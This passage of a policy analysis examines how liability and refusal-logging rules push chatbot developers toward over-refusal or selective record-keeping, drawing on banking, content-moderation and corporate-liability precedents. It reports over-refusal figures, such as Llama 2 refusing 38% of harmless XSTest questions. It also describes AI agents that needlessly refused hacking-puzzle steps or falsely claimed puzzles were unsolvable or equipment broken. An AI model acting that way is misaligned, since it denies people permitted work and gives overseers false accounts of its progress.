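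The banks' own risk ratings of the reports were more flattering. By those ratings, high-risk reports rose by 17% and low-risk reports by 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to appear more diligent. A regulator that received a developer's refusal records would have the same difficulty telling whether the developer's risk scores reflected what it believed or a wish to appear diligent.

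The Italian result suggests that pressure to report need not ruin the reports, at least when inspectors review a bank's whole system and penalties are moderate. A multimillion-dollar verdict over one missed request is closer to the situation Takáts worried about.

American banks still report more each year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury agency that collects the reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also says 11.7% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in 2025 began with a bank's filing of some kind. Some filings are therefore useful, but this figure doesn't show what fraction of the 4.8 million reports anyone needed. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes this kind of financial surveillance, complains that the agency doesn't publish the data needed to judge.

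Documentation rules can also bias decisions. If a bank's staff must write a justification whenever they decide not to report a customer, reporting becomes the easier choice. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks have no duty to document such decisions, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to (FinCEN, 2025). A rule that made AI developers justify risky answers but not refusals would similarly favor refusal. Kamimura's format avoids this bias because it requires no more explanation for an answer than for a refusal.

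### How often do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a test with 250 such questions, including how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them. In February 2025, Anthropic said its Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous version.

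Both models are long out of date, but the figures still show that severe over-refusal can arise without a wave of lawsuits. Llama 2 refused all those questions more than a year before the *Garcia* suit. Meta had trained the model to be cautious, and the training had made it sensitive to words such as "kill".

Developers often include a needless-refusal rate in the system card, a report that accompanies a new model. These rates are hard to compare because each company can choose its own test questions, and ordinary questions will produce far fewer refusals than questions designed to be confusing. A rate for the model alone also leaves out anything a separate filter blocks.

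Refusals are hard to count when the model writes them in its own words. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The puzzles were exercises, so these refusals were needless. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of them because their wording varied.

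The researchers then had an AI model sort whole transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. On 400 samples, its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. While checking them, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable or the equipment was broken, so they changed their definition of indirect refusal to include this. In Kamimura's format, a developer could log the same behaviour as a GENERATE, and an auditor looking for over-refusal would miss it.

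These results come from tests, but a developer's own records could show how often it refuses real users needlessly. Anthropic must already have some estimate, because it bases some of its billing on false-positive rates.

### Did the lawsuits change anything?

Several developers restricted their chatbots after families sued. OpenAI introduced its parental controls and its router for sensitive conversations within about a month of the Raines' suit in August 2025. That October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. Later that month, Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

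Altman's statement is the clearest sign that a developer knowingly accepted some over-refusal, but he didn't mention refusal records, and in the same post he announced plans to relax the restrictions. Character.AI's decision to keep teenagers from opening chats resembles a doctor's decision to stop seeing risky patients. It would barely appear in a refusal log, because a teenager who can't open a chat makes no request for the system to refuse.

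Lawsuits were only one pressure on these companies. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies about risks to children, and parents testified in the Senate. California was finishing its law on companion chatbots, and newspapers were covering the deaths closely. The companies' staff may also have been horrified by what they read. Any of these pressures could have produced the same changes without lawsuits.

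Competition can push developers to refuse less. The Raines allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm in May 2024, when it had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more engaging. A change in refusal rates could also be an unintended effect of training, since a new model may no longer treat a request to kill a Python process as violent.

No published study appears to have linked a change in refusal rates to lawsuits, or to the records a lawsuit might expose. A researcher could look for a link by asking each new version of several chatbots the same harmless questions, then comparing refusal rates on the topic of a new lawsuit with those on other topics. If OpenAI's models began refusing harmless questions about grief soon after the Raines sued, while their answers about chemistry stayed the same, the suit would be a plausible cause. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would be less reliable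 because the rivals might also react to the suit, just as the Chinese doctors reacted to suits against other departments.

Even that study would not isolate the effect of records. To do that, a researcher would need some developers to start keeping detailed refusal logs for reasons unrelated to safety, while others did not. A state law that applied only to companies above a certain size might provide such a comparison.

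### Reasons to refuse less

A developer loses something when it refuses needlessly, especially if its customers can easily switch. In the model, if the developer's share of the benefit rises from 5% to more than 12.5%, it answers the borderline request even without records, because 12.5% of the $80 benefit is $10. A business that pays for thousands of answers a day and can move to a rival next month might give the developer a share that large, but someone using a free chatbot probably wouldn't.

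By OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge shooter largely stopped using ChatGPT after it gave her cautious replies. Such replies might also drive away customers OpenAI would want to keep, such as novelists or nurses.

Anthropic also loses revenue on some needless refusals, because its billing policy waives the fee for some refusals in categories with more false positives. This resembles a proposal by Takáts to charge banks for each report to discourage them from filing useless ones.

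Complete records can expose needless refusals too. A log that contains only harmful answers and safety flags would make every refusal look harmless. If the developer must log each refusal, a business customer can ask how many of its staff's ordinary questions the filter blocked, and a regulator can ask whether the filter treats some groups of users worse than others. The developer's engineers can use the same log to find mistakes, such as the blocked French instruction about how to address users.

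For this to work, somebody has to read the refused requests. Kamimura's entries contain hashes, so they would show that a filter had blocked 10,000 requests about poison, but not whether those requests came from people planning to poison someone or from worried parents. The developer would have to keep the text of at least some refused requests elsewhere long enough to review them.

All this makes it less likely that records alone would cause a large increase in refusals, but the pressure still favors refusal. A needless refusal might lose the developer a subscription worth $20 a month, and no court appears to have held a developer liable for such a refusal, so a legal department that compares individual cases will usually prefer to refuse.

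### Measuring both mistakes

A developer can avoid every harmful answer by refusing all requests, so a regulator should ask for two error rates together. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests that the system answered. The needless-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refused. Publishing both would let people see how much a stricter filter lowers the first rate and raises the second.

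A large share of a chatbot's refusals can be needless even if it refuses few harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests in a month and refuses 1 million of them. An auditor picks 1,000 refusals at random, and reviewers decide that 300 were needless. The true share is then probably between 27% and 33%. That implies about 300,000 needless refusals, or 0.3% of harmless requests. The developer could advertise the 0.3%, while a critic could say that nearly a third of the refusals were wrong. Both would be right, so a report should include both figures.

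Missed harm is much harder to sample. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, an auditor who reads 1,000 answers will almost certainly find none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 300,000. The auditor would therefore have to use software to pick out suspicious answers first. Dubois and colleagues recommend also checking some of the answers the software did not pick out, since otherwise nobody will notice the harm it misses. They also advise sampling rare but important conversations at a higher rate.

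People will disagree about which refusals were needless. One researcher could label refusals in the hacking puzzles because it was fairly clear whether an agent had tried. Whether a request was harmful is a matter of judgement, and for such questions Dubois and colleagues recommend several reviewers who can't see the software's classification. Cole's thriller request might look harmless to a reviewer who saw only that message and dangerous to one who saw the whole chat. Auditors should therefore read the surrounding conversation, which means more strangers will read people's private chats.

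Publishing both rates would probably make a refusal less useful as a defence. A jury that knew the filter stopped 300,000 harmless requests a month would be less impressed that it had stopped Cole twice. But a plaintiff could use the missed-harm rate as evidence that the developer knew its filter missed harmful requests, so a developer might prefer not to measure that rate unless a law required it to or limited the rate's use in court. The FAA's promise not to punish airlines over their own flight data is one model for such a limit.

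Another option is to lower the penalties for honest mistakes. Takáts suggested smaller fines, and a fine-free period for banks that report well. Smaller damages against chatbot developers would reduce over-refusal by lowering their expected liability. But they would also leave Adler with less compensation for the harm to her lungs, and a developer that faced almost no liability might stop looking for dangerous requests, like a bank that stops monitoring its customers.

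A narrower remedy comes from work on drug alerts. The federal government paid for a project to agree on a shorter list of important drug interactions, which software makers could cite to justify leaving out the rest. Ridgely and Greenberg argued that a widely accepted list would probably become part of the standard of care, making it hard to sue a doctor over an interaction that wasn't on it.

Experts could draw up a similar list of requests that chatbots should normally answer, such as what to do after swallowing bleach or which household cleaners not to mix. A developer whose chatbot answered them accurately could point to the list in court. The list would need regular revision, and people would try to disguise dangerous requests as approved ones. It would also do little for novelists, because experts are unlikely to approve requests for realistic instructions on making poisonous gas.

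## Do refusal records push developers to log selectively?

A developer that fears what its refusal records might prove can change the records instead of the chatbot. This is cheaper than retraining a filter, and users won't notice. The developer in Adler's case could change its records in four ways.

| Form | What the developer might do | What a signed log would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking for harm | Switch off the monitoring program that flagged the answer at 21:31 | Nothing, because the answer looks like any other GENERATE |
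| Not logging what it finds | Leave the 21:31 exchange out of the log | A registered ATTEMPT with no outcome, but not a request that never entered the log |
| Labelling events favourably | File the 21:16 refusal as an ERROR, or a partial answer as a DENY | A later change to the label, but not a label that was wrong from the start |
| Deleting early | Erase the entries after a month | The missing entries, if the outside service still has its own log, but not the loss of the chat text |

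A developer might file a refusal as an error because an error is weaker evidence that it recognised a danger. It also wouldn't count as a needless refusal. Kamimura reserves ERROR for system failures, but nothing in the format checks this. If a developer that had logged 50 refusals and 10 errors in 1,000 requests moved 20 of the refusals, its totals would still balance:

> 1,000 = 30 + 940 + 30

An auditor might notice that errors had tripled, but probably wouldn't notice if the developer had relabeled only two or three refusals as errors. The opposite trick, filing a partial answer as a refusal, is harder to catch because a DENY entry has no standard field for a hash of the output, so it wouldn't identify what the system had written.

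Early deletion is easier to detect but may be legitimate. Kamimura suggests keeping entries for at least six months for voluntary transparency, two years where regulators require records, and five years for the highest assurance, but these periods aren't binding. Kamimura also recommends crypto-shredding, destroying the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it. A developer could use this to honour a user's deletion request or to get rid of an embarrassing conversation.

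A signed log therefore works best against changes made after an injury. It does nothing about a developer that avoids looking for harm.

### When a company would rather not know

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but raises it by producing evidence of the wrongdoing that still happens. If the second effect is larger, a company that cares only about profit won't monitor.

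Their example has a company whose employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them. The authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. Monitoring reduces the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. If F is the fine for each detected offence and M is the cost of monitoring, the company expects to pay:

> Without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
>
> With monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

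Monitoring prevents two of the five offences but raises the company's liability from F to 1.5F, however large the fine. Raising the fine makes the problem worse because it widens that gap. The company's liability would fall only if monitoring cut the number of offences to fewer than two.

Even when monitoring reduces liability, the company may gain too little from it. In another of their examples, monitoring cuts the offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. The company's expected fines fall by only a third of F. If F is three times the harm from one offence, the company saves an amount equal to the harm from one offence, while society avoids the harm from three.

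Fear of being caught might make an employee behave better, but it doesn't affect a chatbot, so logging reduces harmful answers only if engineers read the log and repair the filter. If nobody does, the developer gets the extra liability without the benefit. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, though they say their analysis also applies, with changes, to accidents.

They also distinguish monitoring from prevention, which makes wrongdoing harder without making it easier to detect. Strict liability gives a company good reasons to invest in prevention. On this theory, the developer would still want a filter that stopped Cole at 21:16 but might not want a record of what the filter missed. In practice, monitoring and prevention can be hard to separate, since engineers need to know what a filter misses to improve it.

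The argument assumes that some wrongdoing continues despite the monitoring and that outsiders have a real chance of getting the company's evidence. Both are realistic for a chatbot, because no filter is perfect and discovery gives plaintiffs access to company files. The argument also assumes that the company cares mainly about profit and, most importantly, that the penalty is the same whether or not the company monitored.

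That last assumption fits product liability better than negligence. A developer sued for negligence can defend itself by showing that it monitored its system carefully, and Adler can argue that a developer that never looked was careless. Arlen and Kraakman show that a legal duty to monitor can remove the problem, because if a company that monitors properly escapes the fine altogether, the evidence it collects no longer adds to its liability. This works only if courts can decide how much monitoring is enough, and no settled standard exists for chatbots.

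### When silence looks like bad news

Another economic argument is that companies will reveal what they know because buyers will assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. Grossman (1981) made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom made it in a separate paper the same year.

Suppose four developers have measured their filters and found that they miss 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of dangerous requests. If none publishes its rate, customers assume the average of 2.5%. The developers at 1% and 2% can look safer by publishing. Customers then know that the other two average 3.5%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everybody can work out its rate, a result economists call unravelling.

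The result holds only if disclosures are truthful and cost little. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the result relies on antifraud laws strong enough to stop sellers from lying. Customers must also agree on what counts as good and know that the seller has the information.

The last condition fails when a developer may never have measured its filter. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each of the four rates, and only one of each pair has measured. The measured developers at 1% and 2% publish. The other six stay silent and average about 2.8%, so the measured developers at 3% and 4% look better if they don't publish. Customers can't distinguish them from developers that don't know their rates.

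People also disagree about what a good refusal record looks like. A high refusal rate might reassure a parent and annoy a novelist, and a developer can't choose who reads the figure it publishes. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safest choice when a company doesn't know what its audience prefers. They also cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, so silence doesn't always indicate a poor result.

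Industries don't behave as if unravelling were reliable, either. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display hygiene grades. If customers could already identify the dirty restaurants by their silence about hygiene, most restaurants would have had little reason to object.

The two theories can both be right because they concern different decisions. Grossman and Milgrom explain why a company might reveal information that everyone knows it has, while Arlen and Kraakman explain why it might avoid collecting information. If Adler can prove that the developer has a log, refusing to produce it will look terrible. A developer that wants to protect itself therefore has more reason to avoid creating evidence than to hide it later. A widely adopted standard for logs would reduce this temptation, because customers and juries would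 expect every serious developer to have one.

### How moderating content became a liability

Early internet law gave online services a similar reason not to review what they carried. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued CompuServe, saying that a newsletter on the service had defamed it. An outside firm wrote the newsletter, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review it before it appeared. A federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop or a library, which is liable for defamatory material only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

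Prodigy, a rival, advertised itself as a service for families. It had rules about content, software that screened messages for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user on its financial message board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control the content of its boards. A publisher, unlike a bookshop, can be liable for defamation without having had notice of the defamatory statement. Prodigy said it could not manually review the roughly 60,000 messages it received each day, but the judge thought it had accepted the risk by promising to moderate.

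Together, the two decisions rewarded services for not moderating. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230, so that moderating users' posts would no longer make a service liable as their publisher. The congressional report on the bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision the law was meant to overrule.

A federal appeals court extended the protection the next year in *Zeran v. America Online*, holding that a service isn't liable for a user's defamatory post even after someone complains about it. The court reasoned partly that if notice created liability, a service that screened messages would have notice more often and so face more liability. Adler's lawyers treat the block at 21:16 as this kind of notice.

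These cases are only suggestive evidence about logging. Prodigy faced liability because it exercised control over what users posted, not because its records helped someone prove a case. *Stratton Oakmont* was a single trial court's decision, and Congress passed Section 230 about nine months later, so nobody knows how many services would have stopped moderating. Section 230 removed that reason to stop by removing the liability, but it also protected services that made no effort to moderate. A similar law for chatbots would give developers less reason to avoid keeping records but would probably leave Adler with no claim.

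### What platforms record about themselves

The best evidence of what companies do when they must log their own safety decisions comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the user broke, whether automation was used, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send a copy without personal data to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing record with prescribed contents for individual decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the database as revolutionary because earlier reports gave only totals covering six months or more.

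In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They compared the records with the platforms' own published reports.

X's records were the least consistent. X reported using automation for 74% of its actions against accounts and 37% of its actions against content, but it marked none of its 466,000 database records as automated. Every record also dated the decision to the same day as the original post, which would be unlikely if people had made every decision by hand. X's report counted about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, more than four times the number of records it submitted over 100 days.

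Other platforms also reported automation inconsistently. TikTok reported removing 45% of content automatically, but the database showed 95%. Facebook and Instagram described millions of automatic removals in their reports, yet labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. They may have considered a decision only partly automated if staff checked the software's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues disagreed with that reading because no person takes part in the individual removal.

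An innocent mistake can look like a false record. Snapchat attributed several hundred actions to "Trusted Flaggers", a legal status no organisation yet had. It already ran its own programme with the same name, and its staff probably confused the two.

The problems have lasted. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined the database during a major election to see whether platforms had fixed the early gaps. According to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, research at the database's launch and a year later found the same kinds of problems. They then studied 630 million records from the second half of 2025, after the European Commission had introduced standard templates for the platforms' reports. All eight platforms still had substantial inconsistencies. The differences were especially large for action that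 platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their own rules:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
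| X | None | 20.9 million |

X also submitted no records on 52 days, and the typical record arrived a month after the decision.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) warns that the EU's reliance on self-reporting "allows a selective disclosure of information". The audits show that platforms can disclose selectively, but not that they have deliberately done so. Trujillo and colleagues explain that two figures can differ because of mistakes, incompatible software, or differences in definitions, counting methods or time periods. Comparing the figures doesn't show which is right. X's published reports were much better than its database records, which suggests that separate teams had prepared them.

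The errors also don't consistently favour the platforms. Snapchat recorded about 1.76 million actions in the database in response to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had a recall of 0.0015, which would normally mean that it caught 0.15% of the material it should have caught. A company trying to look good would be unlikely to report that figure, which may be a mistake or the result of an unusual calculation.

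Adler would need better evidence than a mismatch to show that a developer had logged selectively on purpose. The best evidence would be an email telling engineers to stop recording answers like the one Cole received. A change in the logging rules shortly after a lawsuit would also help, as would a log that had lost 10% of harmful answers but only 1% of refusals. Even a skewed loss might have an innocent cause, though. If the logging software crashes more often in long chats, and safeguards are weaker in those chats, the log will lose a larger share of harmful answers than of refusals.

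The audits can't detect actions missing from both sources. They also reveal little about harmful posts that the platforms left up, because the database covers only restrictions. The database resembles a chatbot log that includes refusals but no answers, and refusals are the part of the record a developer would most like people to see.

### Honest reasons to keep less

Many developers have good reasons to delete records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they're afraid of committing, and a company can't leak conversations it has deleted. The court order that made OpenAI save chats its users had deleted shows that a company may not be able to keep a promise of privacy in a lawsuit if the data still exists.

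The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also limits how much developers can store, because it requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People have a right to have their data erased, except where the company needs it to meet a legal duty or for a legal claim. These rules would generally still apply to Cole's records if the developer replaced his name with a code but could still link the code to him. A law requiring developers to keep refusal records for a fixed period would give them a much clearer justification for storing them than a general worry about lawsuits.

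Cost is a weaker excuse, at least for text. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million requests a day and stores two one-kilobyte entries for each, or 73 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's entries would cost about $1,500 a month, and storing the chats themselves, at 10 kilobytes each, would cost about $7,300. Backups, security and search would add to this, but a large developer could easily afford the total. If each request instead produced a one-megabyte image, storing a year's output would cost about $730,000 a month, and deleting most of it would be reasonable.

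A store of refused requests is also dangerous because it would contain the wording people use to get around safeguards, and perhaps attempts to plan attacks. Some refused requests include images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess. American law treats such material separately, requiring online services that report it to preserve the contents of the report securely for a year.

A developer may delete most of its records for legitimate reasons, such as privacy, or to protect itself, but the records it keeps should differ depending on the motive. A developer concerned about privacy has no obvious reason to keep refusals for five years and harmful answers for a month. Anthropic's policy of keeping flagged chats for up to two years doesn't look self-serving, because those are often the chats a plaintiff would most want.

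### A duty to log every outcome

Legislators could require every developer above a certain size to record all attempts and outcomes in the same format and keep the records for the same period. This would make it harder to keep only the flattering entries. It would also help careful developers, since a rival with no log could no longer excuse its absence by saying it had never kept one.

The European database suggests that such a duty wouldn't be enough. Platforms already have to submit records with prescribed contents, yet they fill them in differently. In the first 100 days, none of the eight platforms used the optional field for a post's language, although most could presumably have detected the language. Trujillo and colleagues recommend more mandatory fields, clearer definitions, and automatic checks before a platform publishes its report. They also suggest registering hashes of the files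 so that outsiders can detect later changes.

Similar checks would catch a missing chatbot outcome, but not a partial answer labeled as a refusal. To catch those, regulators would have to define a partial answer and compare a sample of chats with their labels. The duty also would not cover requests from people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer never receives them.

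### An outside custodian

The law could require an independent organisation, rather than the developer, to hold the records. The developer could then no longer delete a harmful exchange on its own after hearing from Adler's lawyers. The organisation could hold the chats in encrypted form and release the key only when a judge ordered it.

Arlen and Kraakman see several problems with hiring outsiders to monitor a company. Insiders usually understand the business better, and the company may withhold information that the outsiders need. It may also quietly persuade the monitor, whom it pays, to overlook things. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning the custodian and funding it through a levy on developers. But the custodian would still hold only what it received, so it would have to copy traffic before the developer's software could filter it, as the independent recorder did in Dai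 and colleagues' experiments.

That arrangement would create a second copy of millions of private conversations, which thieves and foreign governments would want. Giving the custodian only hashes would be much safer, but Adler would still depend on the developer for the text.

### A presumption against whoever lacks the record

Courts could assume that a missing record would have hurt the developer's case, much as Florida courts may do when a hospital carelessly loses its surgical notes. A developer without the record would then be at a disadvantage in court, even if nobody could prove what it knew.

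Suppose Adler would have an 80% chance of winning with the text of the 21:31 answer and a 30% chance without it. A dishonest developer would benefit from losing the text. A presumption that raised her chance to 80% when the text was missing would remove that benefit, but it would treat an honest developer just as harshly if a server failure had destroyed a harmless answer that would have cleared the developer.

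A broad presumption would also encourage developers to keep all their records indefinitely. To avoid this, legislators could limit it to records that the law requires developers to keep, for as long as the law requires them. Developers should also be able to rebut it with evidence that a loss was accidental. The presumption still wouldn't apply to a developer that kept Cole's chat but never checked how often its filter failed, unless the law also required that check.

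### Protection in exchange for completeness

The last remedy reduces the legal risk of keeping a full record. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had created an evidentiary privilege for companies' environmental audits. A company generally kept the privilege only if it promptly reported and corrected the violations it found. Some states protected photographs and notes as well as the final report.

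Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws were better than ordinary strict liability but still badly designed. A privilege removes one reason not to audit but doesn't give the company a reason to audit. It also hides evidence about individual wrongdoers, so the government has to spend money finding out what the company already knows. And because it protects only audits, companies may choose them over more effective monitoring.

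Another option is to let prosecutors use the evidence against anyone except the company that collected it. Under such a rule for chatbots, the police could use the log against Cole, but Adler could not use it against the developer, so most of the disadvantage would fall on her.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to keep the evidence available and set a high default penalty, with a lower one for companies that monitored, investigated and reported properly. A version for chatbots could leave Adler's compensation unchanged but protect a developer with complete records from punitive damages and regulators' fines.

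A reduced fine encourages a company to report its own crime only if the reduction is large enough. When Arlen and Kraakman wrote, a large company that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might have its fine cut by only half under the federal sentencing guidelines. They pointed out that such a company would have no financial reason to report unless it had at least a 50% chance of being caught anyway.

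The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Adler's case. Suppose her injury is worth $5 million in damages, and she has a 50% chance of proving her claim with complete records but only a 20% chance without them. The developer then expects to pay $2.5 million if it keeps the records and $1 million if it doesn't. Keeping them would save the developer money only if losing a case without them meant paying more than $12.5 million, since 20% of that is $2.5 million. The figure would be lower if the records also helped engineers prevent injuries.

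A penalty that large could bankrupt a small company over an accident, so courts would need to distinguish gaps caused by a failed server from deliberate ones. The developer would also have to look for harm to qualify for the lower penalty. Otherwise, it could earn the reduction with a complete log that nobody read. Regulators could require it to review a random sample of answers each month, along with those its software flagged as suspicious, and to record what it did about the harmful ones.
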